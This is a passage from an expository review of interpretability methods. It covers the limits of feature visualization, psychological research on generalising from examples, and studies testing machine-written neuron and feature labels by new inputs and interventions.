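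In language models, generated inputs can be even further from real ones. A program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel, so *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) used arbitrary blends of BERT's 30,522 tokens. For 924 neurons, the best blends produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real token. The blends didn't resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest token was 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". The researchers take this as evidence that single neurons don't encode words, but acknowledge that the blends may be adversarial, since no penalty kept them near real words. When they instead optimised a blend for 250 neurons that a particular word activated strongly, the nearest token was that word in 67% of cases. The method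 can therefore recover a word when many neurons constrain the search, but a blend that excites one neuron is weak evidence of how that neuron responds to real text.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Even a perfect generated image would show only where a unit's activation is highest. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this guarantees very little about the unit's other activations. They treat a unit as a function *f* that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every possible input. They suppose that a researcher knows which inputs produce the highest and lowest activations, and knows those two values, *M* and *m*. They then ask how well any rule could use these four facts to predict *f*(*x*) for a new input *x*.

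A crude rule for predicting a unit's activation is to always guess halfway between its minimum *m* and maximum *M*, which is never wrong by more than (*M* − *m*)/2. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for every network with the same highest and lowest points. This remains true even if the researcher also knows that the function is increasing, or that it consists of straight pieces.

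With a single input number between 0 and 1, the reason is easy to see. Compare these two increasing functions:

- *f*(*x*) = *x*
- *g*(*x*) = *x*/9 up to *x* = 0.9, and 9*x* − 8 after that

Both *f* and *g* are lowest at 0, where they equal 0, and highest at 1, where they equal 1, so a perfect generated input would be the same for both. But at *x* = 0.9, *f* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1. Any single prediction for that point based only on the highest and lowest points will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the functions. The proof uses a more extreme pair, in which one function is at its minimum at an input where the other is at its maximum, so the error there must be at least 0.5 for one of them.

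If *x* measured how much a texture resembled fur, the first unit would respond to anything fairly furry, while the second would barely respond until the match was almost perfect. A researcher could tell them apart by testing photographs with moderately furry textures, but not by generating a better image of fur. Geirhos and colleagues point out that top-activating photographs have a similar limitation. Two functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly elsewhere, even near those points.

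Knowing more about the function can rule out some possibilities. If a researcher knew that the activation never changed more than twice as fast as *x*, then a value of 1 at *x* = 1 would mean a value of at least 0.8 at *x* = 0.9, and *g* would be impossible. If the function had to be a single straight line, its highest and lowest points would determine it, but this works only with one input number. With two, such as the brightness of two pixels, the activation could equal the first pixel's brightness or 1 minus the second's. Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is bright and the second dark, and their minimum of 0 when the brightness is reversed. When both pixels are bright, however, the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0.

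In practice, feature visualization might distinguish these two units. A pixel that has no effect on the activation keeps its random starting value unless a penalty changes it, so it would probably end up different each time a researcher ran the program. The theorem covers only the final inputs and their activations, not what a researcher could learn from repeated runs. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty could make prediction reliable for simple functions of this kind.

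A broader reply is that the theorem proves that misleading functions exist, but not that training often produces them. Participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues did much better than chance with generated images, so real units are at least somewhat predictable at the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues accept that this finding doesn't contradict the theorem, but answer that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how often this happens. Their experiment with generated images covered only the last layer of one network, and they say that other networks might give different results.

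They did test one prediction of their theory, that people should do better with units that behave more like straight lines, because simpler functions are easier to infer from their highest points. They used 84 Inception-V1 units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured people's accuracy. Starting from photographs that strongly activated each unit, they measured how sharply the direction of steepest increase turned as the program changed the image. Units with less turning in the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy. But when the researchers measured how far the program's whole path departed from a straight line, the correlation was only 0.02. They describe the evidence as preliminary, which seems right because the result depends so heavily on the measure.

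For now, they recommend always pairing feature visualization with photographs from a dataset, and using it to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. The experiments with people support this advice and give some reason to look at the photographs first.

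## What psychology says about learning from examples

Psychologists have long studied how people infer a general idea from a few examples, usually with new words, numbers or shapes. Someone who reads ten top-activating examples and writes a label does much the same thing. In theory, ten examples can justify great confidence in a label, but this depends on how they were chosen, and sorting by activation is a poor way to choose them for this purpose.

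### The size principle

Suppose a person reads ten sentences that illustrate an unknown topic, and all ten are about chess. The topic could be chess or board games in general. But if it were board games, it would be a strange coincidence that none of the sentences mentioned draughts or backgammon. Psychologists call this reasoning the size principle. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson, 2017) states that hypotheses that pick out fewer objects should count for more when people generalise.

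To make this exact, assume that each example is an independent random draw from the concept. If a concept *h* covers |*h*| possible examples, the probability of drawing a particular series of *n* examples is 1/|*h*|ⁿ, provided they all fit the concept. Now compare a narrow concept with one that is *k* times wider, when the examples fit both:

P(examples | narrow) / P(examples | wide) = *k*ⁿ

If there are five times as many sentences about board games as about chess, one chess sentence favours "chess" by a factor of 5, and three favour it by 125. Ten favour it by 5¹⁰, about 9.8 million. Even a reader who initially thought "board games" was a thousand times more likely should favour "chess" by about 9,800 to 1 after ten chess sentences.

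The calculation works only if the concept determined which examples appeared. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, call this strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks objects at random from everything available and then says whether each one belongs to the concept. The concept doesn't affect which objects are picked, so the factor is 1 however many examples there are. The same is true if someone takes ten sentences from a chess magazine and learns that they all fit the topic. Sentences about draughts had no chance to appear, so their absence is not evidence.

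People seem to follow the size principle to some extent. Shafto and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and Tenenbaum in which children and adults applied a new word more broadly after learning it from one example than from three. But Peterson calls the case for treating the principle as a general law "far from conclusive".

### Examples from a teacher

People often get examples from someone who wants them to learn, and such a person doesn't choose at random. Shafto and colleagues call this pedagogical sampling and describe it with two linked rules:

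*T*(*d* | *h*) ∝ *L*(*h* | *d*)^α

*L*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *T*(*d* | *h*) P(*h*)

*T* is the probability that a teacher with concept *h* in mind will choose examples *d*. *L* is the probability the learner assigns to *h* after seeing those examples, and P(*h*) is the probability the learner assigned to it beforehand. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the teacher prefers helpful examples. Each rule depends on the other, so the calculation starts by assuming that the teacher chooses at random, then applies the two rules in turn until the values stop changing.

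Suppose a teacher has a topic in mind, either "chess" or "board games", and the learner considers them equally likely. The teacher can show one sentence, about either chess or draughts. A teacher choosing at random would illustrate "board games" with the chess sentence half the time, so a learner who sees that sentence should give "chess" a probability of 2/3. But a helpful teacher with "board games" in mind would prefer the draughts sentence, because it rules out "chess". Once the learner allows for this, the probability of "chess" rises to 4/5. Further rounds of this reasoning give 6/7, then 8/9, approaching 1. A single example from a helpful teacher can therefore be as informative as many random ones.

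The researchers tested the model with 73 students, who played a game about rectangles on a screen. Eighteen of them began as teachers, marking points to help someone else guess where a rectangle was. They strongly preferred the corners when marking points inside the rectangle, and nearly always stayed close to the edge when marking points outside it. Students who had to guess a rectangle from two points inside it tended to draw one with those points in its corners if they believed a teacher had chosen them, but not if they had picked the points themselves.

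Another experiment separated the effect of the examples from the effect of what people believed about how they were chosen. It used 27 cards showing lines between 8 and 22 mm long, with an average of 14.5 mm. When 28 students were asked to pick three cards to teach someone about the lengths, nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line. A further 84 people each saw three cards, picked either by a teacher or at random, and rated how likely lines of other lengths were to belong to the same category. Regardless of how the cards had been picked, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen them and others that they were random. People who believed that a teacher had chosen the cards generalised less broadly, whether or not a teacher had.

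### How top-activating examples differ

A program selects top-activating examples because they activate a unit most strongly, so they are neither a random sample of the unit's activations nor examples someone chose to teach with. The psychologists did not discuss this case, so what follows is an inference from their theory.

The invented chess unit, which fires strongly on 500 chess sentences and weakly on 9,500 others, shows how much the selection of examples matters. Suppose one hypothesis is that the unit fires only on the 500 chess sentences, and another is that it fires on all 10,000, a set 20 times larger. If ten sentences drawn at random from those that make the unit fire were all about chess, they would favour the narrower hypothesis by a factor of 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. But the ten sentences that make it fire most strongly would be about chess under both hypotheses, because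 any other firings would be weaker, so they don't favour either one.

The top ten sentences are all about chess, which is good evidence that the unit fires most strongly on chess. If it fired equally strongly on all 10,000 sentences, its top ten would be as mixed as a random ten and very unlikely to contain only chess. Readers go wrong when they treat the list as equally good evidence that the unit fires only on chess.

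The size principle also assumes that the examples are independent. In BERT, the top sentences were often neighbours in the embedding space, and a corpus can contain several near-copies of one passage. If ten chess sentences amounted to only two independent draws, the factor of 9.8 million in favour of "chess" over "board games" would fall to 25.

A helpful teacher explaining the chess unit would make a different list. It might include a sentence on another subject that activates the unit weakly and a chess sentence that doesn't activate it at all, much as the students marked points near the edges of their rectangles. In the experiment with lines, a top-activating list would correspond to the three longest lines. Someone who believed a teacher had picked those three would probably guess far too high an average.

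Interpretability researchers know that a program sorted their examples. They may still treat the list as a random sample or a lesson, since those are more familiar sources of examples. The experiments on lines and rectangles can't show whether researchers do this.

### Wason's number task

A researcher who doubts a label can test it, but people often choose tests that couldn't reveal their mistake. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

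Only six students got the rule right the first time. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was "numbers that increase by two". A student with this idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and would hear each time that the numbers fitted the rule. No set that increased by two could have revealed the mistake, because all such sets are also in increasing order.

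The six successful students tried an average of 8.0 sets before announcing a rule, and the 22 others tried 3.7. The six were also much more willing to try sets that conflicted with their own ideas, averaging 1.79 of these for every set that fitted the reasons they had written down, compared with 0.24 for the others. First ideas also tended to last, and in 18 of the 22 cases, the student's reason for the first set became at least part of the first wrong rule.

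Some students reworded a wrong rule instead of replacing it. One began with the rule that each number is two more than the last. Told this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and then that each number comes from adding a fixed amount to the one before. Every set she had tried until then was evenly spaced. She found the rule once she tried 1, 4, 9. Someone revising a unit's label could make the same mistake by rewording it while looking at the same kind of example.

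Wason's starting example made the task unusually hard because 2, 4, 6 suggests a much more specific rule than the true one. He also acknowledged that the students might have expected a puzzle with only one possible answer. But top-activating examples may mislead people in a similar way if the inputs that activate a unit most strongly share something more specific than what makes it activate.

### When positive tests work

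*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) disputes that such behaviour shows a general bias towards confirmation. It describes the behaviour as a positive test strategy, which means checking cases where a hypothesis predicts an event, or where the event is known to have happened. This strategy can expose a wrong hypothesis. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", a student who thought the rule was "numbers increasing by two" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and heard that this sequence did not fit. The strategy failed in Wason's task because every sequence that fit the students' rules also fit the true one.

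Their analysis also applies to units, although they were not writing about networks. A researcher can try inputs that fit the label and see whether the unit fires, or read inputs on which the unit fires and see whether they fit the label. Both are positive tests, but each misses a different error, as the coffee features and the invented chess unit illustrate.

| Label | What the unit fires on | Trying inputs that fit the label | Reading random firings |
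|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee" (too narrow) | Any word with the token "coff" | The unit fires on "coffee", so the error stays hidden | "Coffin" can appear and expose the error |
| "Coffee" (too broad) | Only "frappuccino" and "arabica" | Other coffee words expose the error | Every firing fits, so the error stays hidden |
| "Chess" (partly overlapping) | A quarter of chess sentences and many others | 75% of chess sentences expose the error | 95% of firings expose the error |

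A researcher who does both can therefore catch all three errors. Reading only the top-activating examples is a weaker version of the test in the last column because it leaves out the weak activations.

Klayman and Ha argue that positive testing is often "a very good heuristic" under realistic conditions, and the chess unit shows why. A chess sentence has a 75% chance of exposing the bad label, because the unit fires on only a quarter of them. A random sentence about something else exposes it only if the unit fires, which happens for 9,500 of 998,000 sentences, or about 1%. Most units fire rarely, so testing random inputs that don't fit the label would usually waste much effort. Reading a random sample of the inputs that make the unit fire finds the same errors much faster.

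Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's task in which people succeeded much more often. Instead of saying whether a set fitted the rule, the experimenter called it DAX or MED. DAX meant numbers in increasing order, and MED meant everything else. People made even fewer tests that they expected to fail. But they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and tested each with positive examples, which led them to try sets that didn't fit their first guess about the rule.

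Researchers could borrow this approach by writing a second label for the inputs that don't activate a unit. Most of these inputs would have nothing in common, so it would make sense to start with the ones that resemble the unit's top examples. If a "math" feature doesn't activate on algebra, its second label would be "algebra".

### Explaining and exceptions

Writing a label requires finding something the examples have in common, and looking for an explanation can make people overlook exceptions. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports two experiments in which participants learned to sort artefacts and people into categories. Explaining encouraged them to seek broad patterns, which made them learn less well when the patterns had exceptions.

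In *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, the same three researchers also studied people who were learning to predict and explain the behaviour of individuals. They note that explaining often helps people learn, but it can also lead them to find patterns that aren't real. They attribute both effects to the same tendency to look for patterns that go beyond individual observations.

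This suggests that a researcher who has settled on the explanation "fires on mathematics" for the "math" feature might dismiss as noise a few algebra texts on which it doesn't fire. Someone who only remembered which texts made the feature fire would have less reason to dismiss them. A label should still be an explanation, but researchers could list beside it any examples that don't fit, so that a later reader can judge whether the exceptions form a pattern of their own.

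Scientists may be prone to this too. The philosopher Uwe Peters and his co-authors argue that scientists have a default bias towards generalising too far, and that changes to research methods will work best if scientists also take steps against the bias itself. Their argument is about science in general, and it probably applies more strongly to some readers of examples than to others, given how much the BERT annotators differed in their readiness to report patterns.

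### Prototypes and criticisms

One remedy is to show people examples that a simple summary would leave out. *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduces MMD-critic, a program that chooses prototypes and criticisms from a dataset. Prototypes are typical items that together resemble the dataset as closely as possible, and criticisms are items that the prototypes represent badly.

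MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections differ. To find criticisms, the program uses a score for each item *x*:

*w*(*x*) = average similarity of *x* to the dataset − average similarity of *x* to the prototypes

A score far above zero means the dataset contains many items like *x* but the prototypes don't, while one far below zero means the prototypes overrepresent such items. The program selects criticisms with large scores in either direction, with a preference for ones that differ from one another.

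In a pilot study with people, Kim and colleagues found that the prototypes and criticisms were useful for understanding and reasoning. This is encouraging but limited evidence, and the method was designed to help people understand a dataset. A researcher labelling a unit wants to know which inputs make it fire, so the method would need some adapting.

Even the prototypes would differ from a top-activating list. If ten prototypes represented the chess unit's 10,000 firings in proportion, nine or all ten would be about subjects other than chess. If a researcher instead used the ten strongest firings as prototypes, good criticisms would include the weak firings on other subjects. To find chess sentences that don't make the unit fire, the researcher would have to let the program choose from inputs that don't activate the unit as well as those that do.

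### Do examples improve people's judgement?

Researchers also use examples to explain individual decisions. If a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 7, a program can search the training data for the images whose representations in the network are most similar to that digit's. These nearest neighbours are supposed to help a person understand the decision and judge whether it was right.

*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies of a network that reads handwritten digits. People judged the network's right and wrong answers, with or without examples, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 3% to 60%. The examples affected only how people saw the errors, which they rated as "less incorrect". The examples did not increase trust in the network, which fell once errors reached about 3%.

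An earlier report on the same line of work, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), describes two experiments with 349 participants. In both, people who saw examples considered wrong answers more correct. In the studies by Kenny and colleagues, people still recognised the wrong answers as wrong. This leniency may be reasonable. If the examples show that a badly written 7 looks very much like many 1s, a person may conclude that the network's mistake was understandable.

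All these people had been reading the digits since childhood. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, also tested unfamiliar symbols. They showed 96 English speakers from the United States, Britain and Ireland a network's answers for ordinary digits and for digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Before each script, participants saw a typical image of every digit with its name. Each answer came with three nearest neighbours from the training data. Participants saw 21 answers for each script, nine of them wrong, and rated both the answer and the examples from 1 to 5.

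| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people judged right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that people judged wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples for right answers | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong answers | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages leave out ratings of 3, the middle of the scale. In more than half of the remaining ratings of wrong Kannada answers, people judged the network to be right. Yet they rated the examples for these answers as slightly more helpful than those for wrong answers about ordinary digits, and they spent roughly 15 seconds on each kind. People's feeling that examples help is therefore a poor guide to whether they have understood them.

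Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not improve people's ability to spot errors with unfamiliar digits. Their design can't establish this, because every participant saw examples and might have done even worse without them. The study does show that three similar examples did not make up for not knowing which variations a symbol allows. Someone labelling a unit is often in a similar position, since nobody knows in advance which inputs the network groups together.

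User studies like these are fairly rare. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson note that research on explanation by example has focused on technical methods, and cite a survey that found user tests in only "a handfull" of the works it covered.

### From students to interpretability researchers

The participants in these experiments judged digits, guessed number rules or estimated the lengths of lines. Studies in which people read a unit's examples are more direct evidence, and some of their results fit the psychological findings. The BERT annotators sometimes found patterns in random sentences, and people who could predict a vision unit's most extreme responses from photographs did much worse on slightly less extreme ones. But these studies were not designed to find out why, and they did not compare people who thought the examples were a random sample with people who knew they were the unit's strongest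 examples.

The experiment with lines suggests how to make that comparison. Researchers could give two groups the same twenty top-activating snippets, telling one group that the snippets were a random sample of the unit's firings and the other that they were the strongest of 10,000. Both groups would write a label and then estimate how many of the unit's weaker firings would fit it. If people take account of how the examples were selected, the second group should give lower estimates. If both groups give similar estimates, telling people about the selection is not enough, and they probably need to see the weaker firings. The same experiment would work with language models, which now write most labels.

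## Machine-written labels tested by intervention

Language models that write labels work from the same kind of examples that can mislead people. Bills and colleagues scored the labels that GPT-4 wrote for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Another team tested some of the highest-scoring labels on new sentences and found them much less accurate than their scores suggested. The team also tested a broader set of labels by changing the neurons' activations. In most cases, changing neurons chosen by their labels affected the model's output no more than changing neurons chosen at random.

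### How the score works

GPT-4 first read excerpts on which a neuron fired strongly, printed as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, and wrote a short label. It then received the label and some texts without activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s*ᵢ and the real ones *a*ᵢ:

*r* = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*a*ᵢ − *ā*) / √[Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²]

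Here *s̄* and *ā* are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no such relation. Scale does not affect the score, so predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 10 would score 1 if the real activations were 0, 0, 2 and 4.

Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". They found that people wrote better labels than GPT-4, and acknowledged that a label doesn't cover how a neuron affects the rest of the network. A neuron that fires on full stops could be preparing the model to write a capital letter or helping it count sentences.

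Machine labelling has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that its method could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But researchers still use the correlation score. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several labels, one for each group of similar patterns. A language model then rewrites each label repeatedly to raise its score. In three recent models, the researchers found an average of two to six patterns per neuron. The rewriting raised average scores by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. How much this improves the labels depends on how well the score measures accuracy.

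### High-scoring labels and new sentences

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports a direct check of 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6% of all the neurons). The researchers took each label to mean that the neuron's activation is above zero on every input that fits the label and on no other input.

To get inputs that fit a label, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 matching words or phrases and write a sentence containing each one. To get inputs that make the neuron fire, they searched a large corpus and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the words that made it fire matched the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed faulty or ambiguous ones.

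| What the researchers measured | Their name for it | Name used here | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the inputs that fit the label, the share on which the neuron fires | Precision | Sensitivity | 0.64 |
| Of the inputs on which the neuron fires, the share that fit the label | Recall | Specificity | 0.50 |

The names are easy to confuse because "precision" often refers to what the table calls specificity. The researchers treat the label as a prediction that the neuron will fire, so their "precision" is the share of those predictions that are correct. "Sensitivity" and "specificity" instead measure how well the neuron detects the concept.

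The F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons, so GPT-4's labels contained information about the neurons they described. But on average, the neurons did not fire on 36% of the inputs that fitted their labels, and half of the inputs they fired on did not fit.

The test is stricter than Bills and colleagues' claim, because it counts any activation above zero and they were trying to explain strong activations. Some of the activations on inputs that didn't fit the label may have been weak. But the low threshold can't explain why the neurons failed to activate on inputs that did fit, since a higher threshold would only make those failures more common.

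Some labels were also clearly wrong about what a neuron responds to. A neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003. One labelled as small or minor changes responded about as strongly to their opposites, such as "drastic" and "major". The researchers read 100 labels whose neurons fired on inputs that didn't fit, and at least six had this problem with opposites. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended not to fire on a day unless it followed "on". Its examples probably contained many phrases like "on Wednesday", and GPT-4's label included the day but not the preposition. In most of the errors, however, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to the label.

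Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so a higher score did not mean a more accurate label. But these scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually harder to detect in such a narrow range, so the score may still be informative across all neurons.

### Why the score missed the errors

The score used only ten texts per neuron: five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts all contain "2000" and fit the label. The error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the texts, and it is most likely to do so in a random one. If a share *p* of texts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is

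1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", this chance is about 0.5%. The label could therefore get a perfect score 99.5% of the time, even though the neuron fires on only one of the two years. Someone would need to read almost 700 random texts to have an even chance of finding a counterexample. The sentence test reveals the error easily because its sentences are based on the label, so about half of them should contain "2001".

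The invented chess unit shows that the score can also miss firings outside the label. Its top five sentences would all be about chess. A random sentence contradicts the label "chess" only if the unit fires on another subject (0.95% of sentences) or doesn't fire on a chess sentence (0.15%), so five random sentences would contain no contradiction about 95% of the time, even though few of the unit's firings are on chess sentences.

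More random texts would help, but rare concepts would need very many of them. It is more efficient to write new inputs that fit the label, or to generate them from a feature's examples, as Tian and colleagues did.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

A perfectly accurate label could still describe a neuron that the model doesn't use. To test for use, the researchers ran interchange interventions, in which a neuron takes the value it had on one input while the model processes another. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year:

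1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation, *z*.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to *z* at the corresponding step. Everything else proceeds as usual.
3. Look at the model's answer. If the neuron represents the year and the model relies on it, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

Steering often pushes a unit far outside its normal range, whereas *z* is a value the neuron takes on a real prompt. The swap can still create an unnatural state, because the other neurons continue to reflect 2023.

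The researchers tested six common concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. Labels about these concepts make up about 27% of all labels. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as converting miles to kilometres or completing "The capital of Canada is". For each task, the researchers made 256 pairs of prompts and counted how often swapping activations produced the other prompt's answer.

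They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, so they mainly compared groups of neurons, from 1% of them up to all of them. They chose the groups at random, by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked the neurons to the concept, or by activation correlation, which picks neurons that are highly active on words for the concept and much less active on other words in the test prompts.

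Groups of neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random groups on most tasks. They did better only on numbers, and even there they did much worse than groups chosen by activation correlation, which was by far the best method throughout. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Using the labels to decide which neurons to change would have helped little in editing the model's knowledge of capitals.

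### Bad labels or the wrong unit?

The success of activation correlation shows that the failure was at least partly due to the labels. If neurons were useless for finding where a model handles a concept, no method of choosing them would have beaten random choice. The first layer contained a group of neurons that mattered much more than the rest, and choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels missed it.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the labels, however. Activation correlation used the neurons' responses to the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 had written its labels from general text. Some concepts also had very few labels. Only 0.3% of labels were about time expressions and 0.1% about plurals, but the smallest groups contained 1% of the neurons, so many neurons in these groups probably had labels about something else. Numbers had the most labels, at 13%, which may help explain why they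 were the exception. But 9% of labels were about verbs, and these still did no better than chance.

Other results suggest that single neurons are also the wrong unit. Even the best fifth of a GPT-2 XL layer contains about 1,300 neurons, and in middle and later layers, swaps had an effect only when the researchers included several consecutive layers. A failed swap of a single neuron is weak evidence against its label, because many other neurons may carry the same information and still hold the old value.

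The researchers also used a linear probe to predict, from several neurons at once, whether an input fitted a label. With one neuron, F1 was 0.60 for the neuron that GPT-4 had given the label and 0.29 for a random one. With 16, it was 0.73 for neurons with similar labels and 0.69 for random neurons. Sixteen random neurons thus carried almost as much information about a concept as 16 neurons whose labels mentioned it, as we would expect if the network spreads that information widely.

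Labels written in ordinary language can also be vague. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark, and more than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". The researchers suggest that a formal notation such as a programming language might be better. That would suit labels about spelling or punctuation, but it is hard to see how it would define a concept such as regret.

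### Labels based on a unit's effects

The sentence test and the swaps can disagree because a label written from a unit's examples describes only what makes the unit fire. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) also look at which words the unit makes the model more or less likely to write. One of their features fires mainly on texts about competition in business and finance, but when they amplify it, the model writes about war. Both results would make sense if the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but someone who read only the examples would probably miss the connection to war.

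They tested two ways of finding these words. The first, VocabProj, needs no texts at all. It takes a feature's direction *d* and applies the calculation that the model uses at its last layer to turn activations into a score for each possible next token:

*w* = *U* · LayerNorm(*d*)

*U* is a matrix with one row per token, and LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step. The feature should most strongly promote the tokens with the highest scores in *w* and suppress those with the lowest. The second method, TokenChange, intervenes by setting the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets of text and records which tokens' scores change most on average. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

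The team compared these labels with ordinary ones written from activating examples. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the team steered the model with the feature and with two random features, and GPT-4o mini had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

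Labels from examples generally did better on the input test, and labels from outputs generally did better on the output test. For features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its results), labels from examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, those from VocabProj 56.5% and those from TokenChange 54.9%. Lucky guesses raise all three scores and narrow the gaps between them. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right text, it recognised only about 24% of features from the example labels, 35% from the VocabProj labels and 32% from the TokenChange labels. Labels that combined all three sources usually did better on both tests than labels from any one source.

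The output test may favour labels made from outputs, especially TokenChange labels, because making and testing them both involve forcing the feature to high values. The test measures how well a label predicts the effects of steering, which could differ from what the feature does at its normal strength. But someone who uses labels to choose features for steering needs to know how well the labels predict those effects.

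The team also compared the labels from examples and from VocabProj on 100 features whose labels had both passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. In another 23% the VocabProj label was a more general version of the label from examples, and in 13% the two had no clear connection. Labels may disagree more often among features in general, because these features were included only if both labels passed both tests.

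Output labels can also help when there are no examples. In some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, up to 29% of features never fired on the texts in Neuronpedia's dataset. The researchers used tokens and labels from the two output methods to write new prompts for a sample of these features. At least one prompt activated 62% of the sampled features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from the layers' internal processing blocks. These features had seemed dead only because no text in the dataset activated them. However, 73% of the successes came from a prompt with only one token after the marker that opens a text. Such an input is unusual, so it is weak evidence of when the feature would fire in ordinary writing.

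### A better label can get a lower score

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined machine-written labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven had the wrong scope, seven described inputs when the feature was about predicting the next word, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read. They then built an AI agent that could test sentences, steer the model and revise labels.

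The agent's labels for 27 features were compared with labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling software, and from human interpretability researchers who had also tested prompts and steered the features. In one scoring method, a language model uses the label to decide which passages make the feature fire. On this measure, Delphi's labels averaged 85.1%, the agent's 80.9% and the human experts' 58.0%.

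The human labels better met the researchers' criteria for a good label, but often scored lower as a result. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5%. A person found that the feature also fires on "thus far" and "to date", but the label that included these phrases scored 59%. For another feature, a person found that it predicts an upcoming word related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The agent rarely used steering, which did not raise its scores, and in one case it tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain two percentage points.

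The study is small, and a low score can also mean that a label is too complicated to apply. But the problem may extend beyond these features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports a negative correlation between several input-based scores and one intervention-based score. Choosing labels by input-based scores could therefore produce worse descriptions of what a feature does.

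### Faults of the feature and faults of the label

A low score also doesn't show whether GPT-4 missed a clear pattern or there was no clear pattern to find. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a visual tool that helps people tell these cases apart. They used it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

For each feature, the tool shows labels from three language models, three scores for each label, and 20 examples drawn equally from four levels of activation. Each feature then goes into one of five categories. Two categories are for faults in the feature. "Incoherent splitting" means that two features divide one concept arbitrarily, and "noisy activation" means that the examples have no coherent pattern. Two more are for faults in the label, which may miss a pattern in spelling or wording ("missed syntax") or in topic or tone ("missed context"). The fifth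 is for well-explained features.

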